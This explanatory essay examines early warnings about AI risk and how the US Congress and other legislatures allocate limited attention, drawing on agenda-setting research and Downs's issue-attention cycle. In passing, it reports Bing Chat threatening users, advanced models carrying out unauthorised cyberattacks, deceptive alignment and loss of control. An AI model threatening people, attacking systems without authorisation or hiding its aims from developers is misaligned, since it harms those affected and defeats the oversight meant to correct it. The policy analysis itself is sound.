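# Early government warnings about AI risk, and how legislatures pay attention

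## What the question asks and how legislatures take up an issue

An early warning about AI risk is a message to officials or legislators that artificial intelligence could cause large harm, sent before it has. Researchers, advocacy groups and the heads of AI companies have sent such messages. Elon Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and in 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In December 2026, the Associated Press recalled both remarks in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* and described the warnings as growing louder, with some industry leaders among those urging Congress to step in.

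People disagree about how these warnings affect governments. Some think early warnings lead officials to adopt whatever measure is available, which they are then stuck with. Others expect legislators to forget the warnings as other business takes up their attention. Still others think it makes little difference whether a warning is public or given to officials in private. These are all claims about how legislatures behave, so evidence from other issues and older technologies is relevant, along with the record on AI.

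### The evidence dilemma

A problem that policy researchers call the evidence dilemma underlies the disagreement. The term comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. As quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it warns that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities leap suddenly. A government can in principle repeal an unnecessary rule, but it cannot undo a delay that has made mitigation impossible.

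The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), changes the wording to say that acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions". "Entrenching" implies that the interventions stay in place, which matters because a useless rule is a much worse mistake if it lasts thirty years than if it lasts two. If legislatures revise early rules easily, the case against acting early is much weaker. The report's introduction mentions only "ineffective or even harmful interventions", without saying that they last. Neither passage offers evidence that early rules do stay in place.

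The harms include malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control. Malicious use includes people using AI for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from bad advice to large accidents in which systems act on their own in high-stakes settings. The most extreme harm is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. By December the Associated Press was reporting that the most advanced models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Those attacks do not meet the definition of loss of control as long as people can shut the systems down, but they make the risk much less hypothetical.

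How much evidence should a legislature want before it acts? Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and wrote that the approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers, argued the same year that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". That condition ties the standard of proof to how much a policy commits the government, so it leaves room for light measures based on limited evidence.

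Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the missing evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten users in 2023, for example, the company patched the fault and never published a report on it. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others leave no data until they happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence on AI with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on the climate, and the wording is very similar. They propose starting with rules designed to produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for such rules.

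The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can demand evidence in order to delay action, but not that everyone who demands evidence is trying to delay. An important difference between the cases is that smoking had already killed a great many people by 1965, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested". These limits do not defeat the proposal for evidence-gathering rules, because it does not depend on why people demand evidence.

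Another answer is to sort risks by how severe they are and how safely they can be deferred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets research priorities for a frontier AI company, concedes that precautions taken on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but still rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It would defer other risks, since safeguards are much easier to design once engineers know how a capability will arise. This assumes that AI progress does not usually come in large jumps as long as its inputs grow steadily. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that a sudden leap could make mitigation impossible, so anyone who expects leaps will want to defer much less. So will anyone who expects "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. If deceptive alignment is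 common and progress is extremely rapid, the report cautions, waiting until the risk is clear may not leave enough time for the technical and institutional work.

The dilemma is about when to act, and a warning is not yet an action. If acting early is risky, it follows that warning early is risky only if warnings reliably lead to action.

### Alert, attention, response, persistence

Arguments about early warnings tend to run four things together.

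An *alert* is the act of informing officials or legislators, in public or in private, of a risk before it has caused large harm. A *public warning* is an alert addressed to everyone, through the press, open letters, books or open testimony.

*Issue attention* is the share of a legislature's time that goes to one issue in speeches, hearings, bills and floor votes. When one issue's share rises, the share of at least one other issue must fall.

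A *response* is a measure the government adopts, such as a law, an order, a new institution or even a legal definition of "AI". The *first response* is the earliest of these.

*Persistence* is how long the response stays in force. *Lock-in* is one kind of persistence, in which a first response stays because it came first and has become hard to change, even when people know of a better one.

Each of these can occur without the one before it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Legislators had given AI plenty of attention without yet passing a law. Attention can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to an alert. The Associated Press traced the added urgency of early December 2026 partly to two hearings about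 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. A President can also sign an order on a subject to which Congress has given no time.

The number of hearings is therefore poor evidence about laws, as is a law's age about lock-in. Both sides get much of their confidence from proving one link and assuming the next.

### What can follow an early alert

Five sequels are possible, and each leaves a different trace.

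| Sequel | What an observer would find | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | Speeches, hearings and bills on the issue stay at their earlier level | Private attention, through briefings that leave no public record |
| Attention that fades without action | The issue's share of legislative time rises and falls back, and the government adopts nothing | A lull before legislators return to the issue |
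| A response that the government later revises | Officials amend, replace or repeal the first measure as they learn more | A new party in power that scraps the measure because its rivals wrote it |
| A response that becomes fixed | The measure stays although officials know of a better one, and the cost of changing it is what stops them | A measure that stays because it works, or that nobody has tried to change |
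| A response that increases the danger | Someone pursues the dangerous capability because of the alert, or the new rule itself makes harm likelier | A race that had begun before the alert |

The last outcome includes what writers call an attention hazard, the danger that drawing attention to a risk leads someone to pursue the dangerous thing. This outcome is the hardest to establish because it requires some record of why people acted as they did, and a sequence of dates doesn't show that.

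Fading attention is similarly hard to explain. The claim that other business crowds out a warning is stronger than the claim that legislators lose interest, because it requires that the rise of another issue caused attention to fall. Legislators may also drop a subject because they believe they have dealt with it, or because they are put off by what dealing with it would require.

The view that early warnings fix a legislature's response is compatible with the view that legislators forget. A legislature that adopts a rule and then turns to other things leaves the rule standing, because nobody comes back to amend it. The order of events matters, because a collapse of attention before any response counts against the fear of a fixed response, while a collapse afterwards may help fix it.

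Testing the claim that publicity matters little would require comparing similar public and private alerts. This would be difficult because private alerts that led to no action seldom leave a record.

### From committee to floor

In the US Congress, committees do most of the sifting. Each is a standing panel of members with *jurisdiction* over a set of subjects. The Speaker of the House, advised by a nonpartisan parliamentarian, sends each new bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in any detail. The committee's chair chooses which bills get formal action.

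AI is so broad a subject that it falls under many committees' jurisdictions, which members guard. After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a single select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to a press report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

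The chair may first hold a *hearing*, where invited witnesses give their views and answer questions. Hearings are the most visible form of attention, but they commit nobody to anything, and a bill can advance without one. The more important step is the *markup*, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup on a bill they don't expect to approve. In June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the federal AI standards office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

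A bill that survives markup still needs time on the floor of the full chamber. In the House, majority-party leaders generally decide which bills get it, so some House Democrats directed a protest at Speaker Mike Johnson in September 2026. CBS News's *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that they asked him to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. The House takes up most bills that reach its floor under a fast procedure that limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. Most of the rest follow terms that the Rules Committee sets.

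The Senate is slower because its rules don't let a simple majority end debate on most bills. Senators can therefore filibuster, or threaten to block a bill by prolonging debate, and stopping them usually takes three-fifths of the chamber. Both chambers must then agree to an identical text. The President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the Congressional Research Service calls overrides rare. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends must start again.

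These thresholds limit what an election can do. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats in the new Congress. They will be four senators short of ending a filibuster on their own and well short of overriding a veto, and the President has resisted most limits on the industry. Political scientists call such obstacles *friction*, meaning the rules, costs and habits that keep an institution from responding to new information until pressure has built up.

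### Who sets the timetable elsewhere

In most parliamentary systems the government controls the agenda much more than a US President does, though few cabinets simply dictate it. In *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe*, the political scientist Herbert Döring compared the rules of eighteen parliaments as they stood in the 1980s. Britain and Ireland were the only two where the government alone set the plenary timetable. Even in Britain, opposition parties chose the topic on twenty days a year, and backbenchers had some Fridays.

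In ten more countries a conference of party leaders and officers drew up the agenda, with varying advantages for the government. The French and Greek governments had a larger share of the votes in the conference than of the seats in the chamber. In Germany and Spain, among others, the party groups tried to agree, but a majority of the chamber could overturn the result. Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden left more to the chamber's president. Italy required unanimity among party leaders, who hardly ever reached it. The Netherlands was furthest from government control, since the lower house set its own agenda and individual members could propose items at the start of each sitting.

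These rules determine who is worth telling about a risk. A British minister who takes a warning seriously can find time for a bill, while an opposition member can make a speech. In Washington, a sympathetic committee chair can hold a hearing on the committee's own authority but needs the party leaders' support to go further.

### Executive orders and statutes

A President can also respond without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, a written directive that shapes policy. An order has legal force only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Under rules that President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft usually goes to the budget office, then to the Attorney General, who checks its legality, and then to the President (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Presidents have issued significant orders without following this procedure.

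An executive order is quick to issue and also quick to undo. A later President can generally revoke or modify it, and Congress can cancel its effect if it rests on delegated power, or turn it into law. A statute stays in force until another statute changes it, and the new one must get through the same committees and Senate and face the same risk of a veto. The obstacles that delay a law therefore protect it once it is enacted, which is one of several ways lock-in can begin. Obernolte's bill would make the AI standards office a legal requirement, whereas the executive branch now maintains it by choice.

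The accord on AI that President Trump signed with six technology executives in September 2026 fits neither side of this distinction. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary and built largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company could abandon these measures without any official having to revoke anything.

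## How a legislature divides limited attention

A committee chair who wants to pursue a warning about AI needs staff, hearing days and, later, floor time, all of which are already in demand for other business. Political scientists have studied for decades how much room a legislature has left for new issues and what has to happen before it takes one up. Most of the data in this research come from the United States.

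### Business that Congress has to do

The political scientist Jack Walker argued in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977) that legislators who choose the subjects of debate also determine its terms and leading participants. But senators "exercise little discretion over the scheduling of items for debate", he wrote in a passage quoted in Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012). The Constitution mandates some of their business, and much more of it comes from maintaining existing federal programmes.

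Walker placed Senate business on a scale from required to chosen. Annual spending bills and programmes whose legal authority is about to expire sit at the required end. Problems that recur irregularly come next, followed by crises that politicians cannot safely ignore, such as a terrorist attack or a massive oil spill. The problems that senators pick from the many proposed by activists among them sit at the other end, and there are far fewer of them. Adler and Wilkerson draw a similar line between "compulsory" and "discretionary" issues, and argue that compulsory issues take up time that Congress could otherwise spend on other things.

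Congress creates some of its compulsory business itself by giving laws expiry dates. Unlike a permanent law, a temporary one lapses if Congress does nothing, leaving no policy at all, so the expiry date forces a committee to return to the subject. In December 2010, for example, Congress extended the Bush tax cuts two weeks before they ran out, with majorities of both parties in both chambers. Adler and Wilkerson think legislators write such dates on purpose, so that busy colleagues will look at a programme again. These reviews leave less room for new subjects, and the number of temporary programmes has grown with the federal government.

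Congress also packs more into each law than it used to. It passed about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, while the pages of legislation rose from around 2,600 to well over 6,000. The average law therefore grew from about three and a half pages to more than thirteen. Legislators can add a new proposal to one of these large bills, usually the annual defence authorisation. *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) describes that bill as "must pass" legislation at a time when other authorisation bills have declined. Advocates who want a proposal included need a text ready before the bill advances.

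An early warning is about a harm that has not happened, so it starts out among the discretionary issues, where agenda space is scarcest. An event, pressure from voters, or a member who writes it into a bill that has to pass can get it onto the agenda. In 2003 a Republican Congress and President passed a large expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, although their party was not known for expanding welfare. Pollsters had told party leaders that the rising cost of prescription drugs could hurt them at the next election. Being in power let Republicans decide what the law contained, including a ban on federal negotiation of drug prices, but in Adler and Wilkerson's account it does not explain why Congress took up the issue. A warning that frightens voters might likewise get AI onto the agenda without giving those who issued it any say in what Congress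 does.

### Many committees, one floor

Committees let a legislature work on many subjects at once, so one can hear witnesses on farm subsidies while another amends a bill on chip exports. The floor can take only one bill at a time, and party leaders can push only a few in any month. Policy & Politics (2026), an academic journal's blog, calls the move from handling many issues in parallel to handling one at a time a "serial shift", and notes that leaders who prioritize an issue also prioritize the advocates and conflicts attached to it. A warning sent to a committee competes with that committee's other business, while one that reaches the floor competes with every other issue before the legislature.

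By one count, floor time has been especially short recently. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) reported that the House cast fewer votes in 2025 than in the first session of any Congress in over 35 years, and that the Rules Committee had blocked seven of every ten amendments submitted to it under Speaker Johnson. Their report is partisan, and they blame Republican leaders. Fewer votes do not prove that members had less time, since leaders can leave time unused.

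Jurisdiction limits who can act on an issue. The University of Washington compared the two committees that handle taxes and trade in the Congress of 2011 and 2012. Seventeen bills from the House Ways and Means Committee became law, but only one from the Senate Finance Committee did, even though the same party held the Senate and the presidency. This is because the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House, so even a Finance Committee senator who was convinced that a tax measure was needed would have to wait for the House.

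A new issue may also have no committee responsible for it. Committees claim authority over a problem after it has reached the agenda, according to research that Dye summarises in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*. Agencies then hire specialists and interest groups organise around the problem. All of them have reasons to keep it on the agenda, so attention is easier to get the second time. Someone who raises an early warning has no such network to call on, and may have trouble finding out whom to tell about a subject like AI, which can fall to several committees at once.

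### Staff and expertise

Members of Congress rely on staff to tell them which warnings deserve time, but few staff know much about AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further instructions (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*). In June 2026 two members released a nearly 270-page draft framework for frontier AI, which an aide who has never worked on the subject would struggle to judge.

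Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee heads, under a board of twelve legislators balanced between the parties. Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government, when it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls this team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

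Companies fill much of the gap with briefings, which tend to suit their interests. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, though only part of this spending concerned AI. Privately funded fellowships also place technologists in congressional offices, and critics object that some of these fellowships have ties to the industry. Germany kept its equivalent of the abolished office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched. In-house expertise appears to help a legislature understand a new technology sooner, though a study is only an early step toward a law.

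Dye compared the summary of each congressional hearing from 1969 to 2021 with those of all earlier hearings on the same topic, and rated a hearing as more novel if its summary used new words or differed more in meaning. Academics made up a larger share of the witnesses at novel hearings, and the share from think tanks and government agencies grew as an issue became familiar. Dye's explanation is that universities reward original work whether or not a politician wants it, while think tanks have to show their donors that someone uses theirs. But academic writing also takes the most effort to absorb, so if Dye is right, early warnings tend to reach overworked staff in the form that is hardest for them to use. The data record who testified, but not whether anyone on the committee changed their mind.

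### How friction builds up pressure

Scarce time is a bigger problem because legislatures don't give each issue the share it deserves, adjusted a little every year. The leading explanation is the theory of *punctuated equilibrium*, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the 1990s. It holds that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in bursts. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) explains at book length how governments process information in this way. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) is shorter and opens with the history of Social Security, the federal pension system.

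Congress amended Social Security substantially in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes in eleven years, even though Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform, commissions recommended it, and committees held hearings and reported bills. Members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, as the war and other matters took up their attention. Expansion would even have raised money for the government, because new contributors would pay in long before they drew pensions. Then in 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more people. Spending on the programme grew 3% in the year before the reform took effect, 25% in the next year and 37% in the year after that.

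Jones and colleagues explain this pattern by four kinds of cost involved in reaching a decision. *Cognitive costs* arise because people can attend to only a few things and may not realise that there is a decision to make. *Information costs* are those of finding out what they need to know once they realise this. *Decision costs* are those of getting enough people to agree, including those added by the rules of Congress and the veto. *Transaction costs* come after agreement and are small in lawmaking.

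Without such costs, an institution would respond in proportion to the information it receives. Jones and colleagues write this as *R* = *βS*, where *R* is the change in what the institution does, *S* is the incoming information, and *β* is the benefit from acting on it. With costs, the equation becomes *R* = *βS* − *C*, and the institution does nothing until the benefit exceeds *C*. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) list the usual reasons for legislators who do act to keep their steps small: small mistakes are easier to reverse, people like stable expectations, and overlapping institutions push everyone towards compromise.

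The equation explains why nothing happens for a while, but it does not by itself explain the burst, which requires unanswered pressure to accumulate. Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates together while the forces on them continue, so strain builds until the plates slip, much further than if they had been sliding all along. In a legislature, the rules act as the friction and political mobilisation as the force. When the pressure finally overcomes the rules, legislators make up for years of delay at once.

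An alert can reduce cognitive costs by making officials aware that there is something to decide, and a good one also reduces information costs. It does not reduce decision costs, because a briefing does not change the filibuster.

### A worked illustration

These numbers are invented to illustrate the theory. Suppose a problem worsens by 10% a year, and legislators respond only when it is more than 50% worse than when they last dealt with it. They then raise their attention by the full amount the problem has worsened since then.

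| Year | Size of the problem (100 at the start) | Gap since the last response | Change in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | none |
| 2 | 121 | 21% | none |
| 3 | 133 | 33% | none |
| 4 | 146 | 46% | none |
| 5 | 161 | 61% | +61% |

The problem grows at the same rate throughout (1.1⁵ = 1.61), so nothing special happens to it in the fifth year. A journalist looking for the cause of the jump would probably still attribute it to something in the news that month.

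Suppose that in year 2 an expert persuades legislators that the problem is ten points worse than it looks. They see a gap of 31% in year 2 and 43% in year 3, and still do nothing. In year 4 they see a gap of 56% and respond, a year earlier than they otherwise would have. The alert worked, but it had no visible effect on the legislature's record in years 2 and 3. A weaker alert of three points would bring the year-4 gap to 49% and would not change when they respond.

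These results depend on legislators remembering what the expert told them. If they forget it by year 4, the response comes in year 5 as before. Unlike the problem, which grows whether or not anyone is thinking about it, a warning has a lasting effect only if it leaves something behind, such as a draft bill or a staff member who knows the subject. The theory of friction is therefore compatible with early warnings that matter greatly and with ones that are forgotten. Anthony Downs's account of how public interest rises and fades, the subject of the next section, gives a reason to expect that warnings will more often be forgotten.

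### Measuring attention

Testing the theory requires counting what legislatures attend to over many years. The Policy Agendas Project compiled these counts for the United States, and the Comparative Agendas Project has extended the approach to other countries. Coders read a record of each hearing, law, executive order or news story and assign it to one major topic, such as health. The original American scheme has 19 major topics, and the Danish version has 24. Because the topics stay the same from decade to decade, researchers can follow how attention shifts among them.

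Researchers can measure a shift in attention as the percentage change in a topic's count of hearings or in its share of the agenda. If Congress held 24 hearings on health in 1946 and 12 in 1947, the count changed by (12 − 24) / 24, or −50%. If health rose from 10% of the agenda to 12%, its share changed by (12 − 10) / 10, or +20%. Counts can rise for every topic as the agenda grows, but shares always total 100%, so when one topic's share rises, at least one other's must fall. Researchers therefore cannot cite that fall as evidence that one issue crowded out another.

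The data have limits for a subject like AI. The topics are very broad, so a hearing on AI in hospitals may be counted under health. Counting bills also misses much of what Congress does. *Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills* describes offices that choose between getting visible credit for a bill and getting their policy into law by other means, so the policy in a bill that dies may still become law as a paragraph in another bill.

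Researchers then pool the yearly changes for all topics and examine their distribution. *Explaining Punctuations* plots the changes in federal spending by category from 1947 to 2009. The graph has a tall peak of changes close to zero, very few of middling size, and wide tails of very large ones. If attention adjusted smoothly, most changes would be moderate and the graph would have the bell shape of a normal distribution.

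*Kurtosis* summarises this shape in one number. It is the average of the fourth power of each change's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme changes great weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 99 changes out of 100 were zero and the other one were not, the kurtosis would be about 98, whatever the size of the single change. A high kurtosis therefore means that an institution usually changes very little but occasionally changes a lot.

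### Hearings, laws and budgets compared

Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for American institutions from 305,486 observations. They expected it to be higher where decisions are harder to reach. Markets and elections, where decisions are easiest to reach, should change most smoothly. News coverage should come next, since switching topics takes an editor some effort, but much less than Congress needs to pass a law. Hearings should follow, then laws, which need both chambers and the President. Budgets should come last because they face the same obstacles as laws and also follow rigid routines.

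| Group of series | What it includes | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Elections, the stock market, *New York Times* stories | 6.37 |
| Policy processes | Hearings, executive orders, laws, stories in *Congressional Quarterly* | 22.84 |
| Budgets | Spending that Congress authorised and money the government spent | 72.42 |

The three groups line up as predicted, but the order within the middle group is wrong, because hearings score 28 to 29 and laws only about 24. Jones and colleagues regard kurtosis as too sensitive to a few extreme values, so they also measured how quickly the tail of large increases thins out. A smaller slope means a longer tail and more big jumps. The slopes were 0.885 for *New York Times* stories, 0.647 for Senate hearings, 0.575 for House hearings, 0.507 for executive orders and 0.448 for laws, which is the expected order. Budgets followed a different and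 more extreme curve.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to 32 data series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, none of which was normally distributed. The differences between countries were small compared with those between stages of policymaking within each country, even though parliamentary systems might be expected to adjust more smoothly than Congress because a governing majority can usually pass its bills.

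Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that change everywhere becomes more abrupt from inputs to policy processes to budgets, but the American evidence looks weaker in their own tables. They prefer L-kurtosis, a steadier measure of abruptness on which a normal distribution scores 0.123. Their American scores average about 0.26 for both inputs and policy processes, and about 0.51 for budgets. Laws score 0.25, below both House hearings at 0.33 and *New York Times* stories at 0.28. Belgium shows a clearer rise, from about 0.24 to 0.30 to 0.64, but its figures rest on only ten annual measurements of change. There is strong evidence that budgets change more abruptly than anything else, but the evidence that laws change more abruptly than hearings is much weaker and depends on which measure one trusts.

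Both studies also found that large increases are more common than large cuts. Governments seem to enter new areas quickly and withdraw from old ones slowly. Jones and colleagues caution that this asymmetry largely disappears in their data when they use shares instead of counts, but Baumgartner and colleagues used shares and found it in all three countries. If the asymmetry is real, a first response to AI could be large and slow to shrink.

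### Objections to the friction account

Copying can produce fat tails as well as friction can. When people copy one another, a fashion or a panic can turn a small change into a very large one with no build-up of pressure. Jones and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate such cascades from friction. One reply is that all the institutions in a country face the same outside world, so differences between them must come from how they work. But cascades could still explain those differences, because some institutions may be more prone to copying than others. For example, news editors face few formal obstacles, yet coverage shifts sharply in all three countries, and Baumgartner and colleagues accept that friction is "only part of the story".

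An alert issued years earlier may have contributed to a jump in a legislature's attention if the jump came from built-up pressure. If legislators were instead copying each other, the early alert may have played no part, and a well-timed later one might have more effect.

Critics have also suspected that the fat tails come from the data rather than from governments, for instance because budget categories change their definitions or because pooling mixes unlike things. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), a conference paper, removed the doubtful series from the American budget data and found only small differences in the overall shape. This supports the finding for budgets, which were already the best-supported case. Workman and Thomas (2024) report continuing debate about whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory is about. They also note that researchers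 have found the same pattern of small changes and sudden large ones in many countries, including authoritarian ones.

A more practical complaint, which the theory's defenders accept, is that it does not predict when a jump will come. Seismologists cannot date the next earthquake either, but they know roughly how often large ones occur. Baumgartner and colleagues add that jumps in politics are hard to predict because the threshold moves. It falls when legislators are already busy with a related subject and rises in a war or an economic crisis, so the fixed 50% is the least realistic part of the illustration. Elections are not a reliable guide to timing either. Of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments announced in the Queen's speech, only six came in a new government's first year, according to research by John and Jennings that Baumgartner and colleagues cite.

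This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to use. When an alert produces no visible response, pressure may be building or the alert may have failed, and the theory fits both. Distinguishing between them requires other evidence, such as what staff remember or what ends up in the eventual bill.

### Whether legislators lead or follow

If legislators mostly follow the public's attention, a public warning can reach them in a way that a private briefing can't, but if they mostly lead it, telling them directly may be more efficient. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, tested this with Twitter messages that legislators and citizens sent during the US Congress of 2013 and 2014. They used software to sort the messages into topics, then tested whether legislators' attention to a topic predicted citizens' later attention better than the reverse. Legislators were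 more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after accounting for media coverage, and legislators responded more to their own supporters than to the general public.

Posting on Twitter takes a politician almost no effort, so the study measures a form of attention that requires very little. It also shows which group shifted its attention first, which doesn't establish that one group caused the other to shift. Still, it suggests that a warning is more likely to reach a legislator through the people who vote for them than through general alarm.

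Walgrave, Soroka and Nuytemans (2008) followed Belgian media, parliament and government through the 1990s and found that news coverage also had some influence on what politicians took up. Newspapers mattered more than television, and the effect was larger for some issues, such as crime and the environment. Parliament followed the media somewhat more than the government did. The friction account would predict this, because asking a question in parliament is easy. Jones and colleagues group news coverage with the inputs, but they reject explaining policy outputs by relating them to the news, because journalists often report what policymakers are already doing and policymakers can manipulate the coverage.

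Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson (2009, as reported by Baumgartner and colleagues) found that the American government reflects public priorities better in the early stages of policymaking than in the later ones. A public warning that persuades voters is therefore more likely to lead to a hearing than to a law.

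## The issue-attention cycle and the openings for action

When voters do take up a warning, their interest may fade before Congress can pass a law. The economist Anthony Downs offered the best-known explanation of why. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that concern about most domestic problems in America follows an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem leaps into prominence and then fades while still largely unsolved. He was writing during a surge of interest in the environment that had come on much faster than any change in the environment itself. The five stages of the cycle vary in length but almost always come in this order:

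1. *The pre-problem stage.* The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* The public suddenly notices the problem and believes that the country can solve it fairly soon.
3. *Realising the cost of significant progress.* People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, partly because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Smog, for example, comes from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.
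4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. *The post-problem stage.* The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

An early warning belongs to the first stage, and Downs attributes little of what follows to such warnings. His example of a trigger for the second stage is the urban riots of 1965 to 1967.

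People who cite the cycle tend to forget that, according to Downs, the institutions, programmes and policies that governments may create during the surge of attention "almost always persist" into the last stage, when the public has moved on. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty and still in existence in 1972. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished the replacement in 1981, but some of its programmes, such as the Head Start preschools, moved to other departments and are still running.

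The environment followed a similar course. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed ten years of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, yet support for environmental protection had held up. *Public Opinion on the Environment*, also from Resources for the Future, describes a "settled" issue that regained its intensity in the early 1980s, when many people felt that two of President Reagan's appointees did not share their concern. A question about the biggest problem measures what comes to mind first, not what people want the government to do. If AI dropped off such a list, voters might still want rules for it.

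### Which of Downs's conditions AI risk meets

Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to share three characteristics.

Problems that go through the issue-attention cycle tend to harm most people much less than they harm some minority, usually under 15% of the population. AI's present harms fit this description, since few people are victims of AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks at any one time. Loss of control over AI might harm everyone, but nobody suffers from it yet, so no group's daily experience keeps attention on it. Job losses could spread the harm from AI more widely. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will eventually affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. An issue that affects so many people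 at work would be hard to forget, although legislators busy with jobs would not necessarily be thinking about catastrophic risks.

Another of Downs's conditions is that the arrangements causing the harm bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. AI meets this condition. Many people like using it, private investment in American AI had reached $110 billion a year according to a figure cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, and the US and China both see it as a source of national advantage. Strict limits would mean giving up some of these benefits, so Downs's third stage should be severe.

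The remaining condition is that the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting. Interest in the causes of the urban riots fell sharply once riots stopped appearing on television every night. AI does not meet this condition now, because new models and incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face keep making news. But much of the excitement is about what the systems can do, and that excitement could continue while interest in the risks declines.

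AI risk therefore meets two of the conditions fairly well, and could meet the third after a quiet year or two. Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most problems, because pollution is visible, threatens nearly everyone and can be blamed on a few companies. AI risk can also be blamed on a few companies, but the most serious risks are invisible until something goes wrong.

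### Counting agencies instead of headlines

Downs relied on his impressions of public opinion, while Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in what the government did. They noted that Downs never made clear whether governments respond before or after the public learns what a solution costs. If governments respond first, an agency with its own staff and clients is already in place when public enthusiasm fades. People who fear a hasty first response to AI have this sequence in mind.

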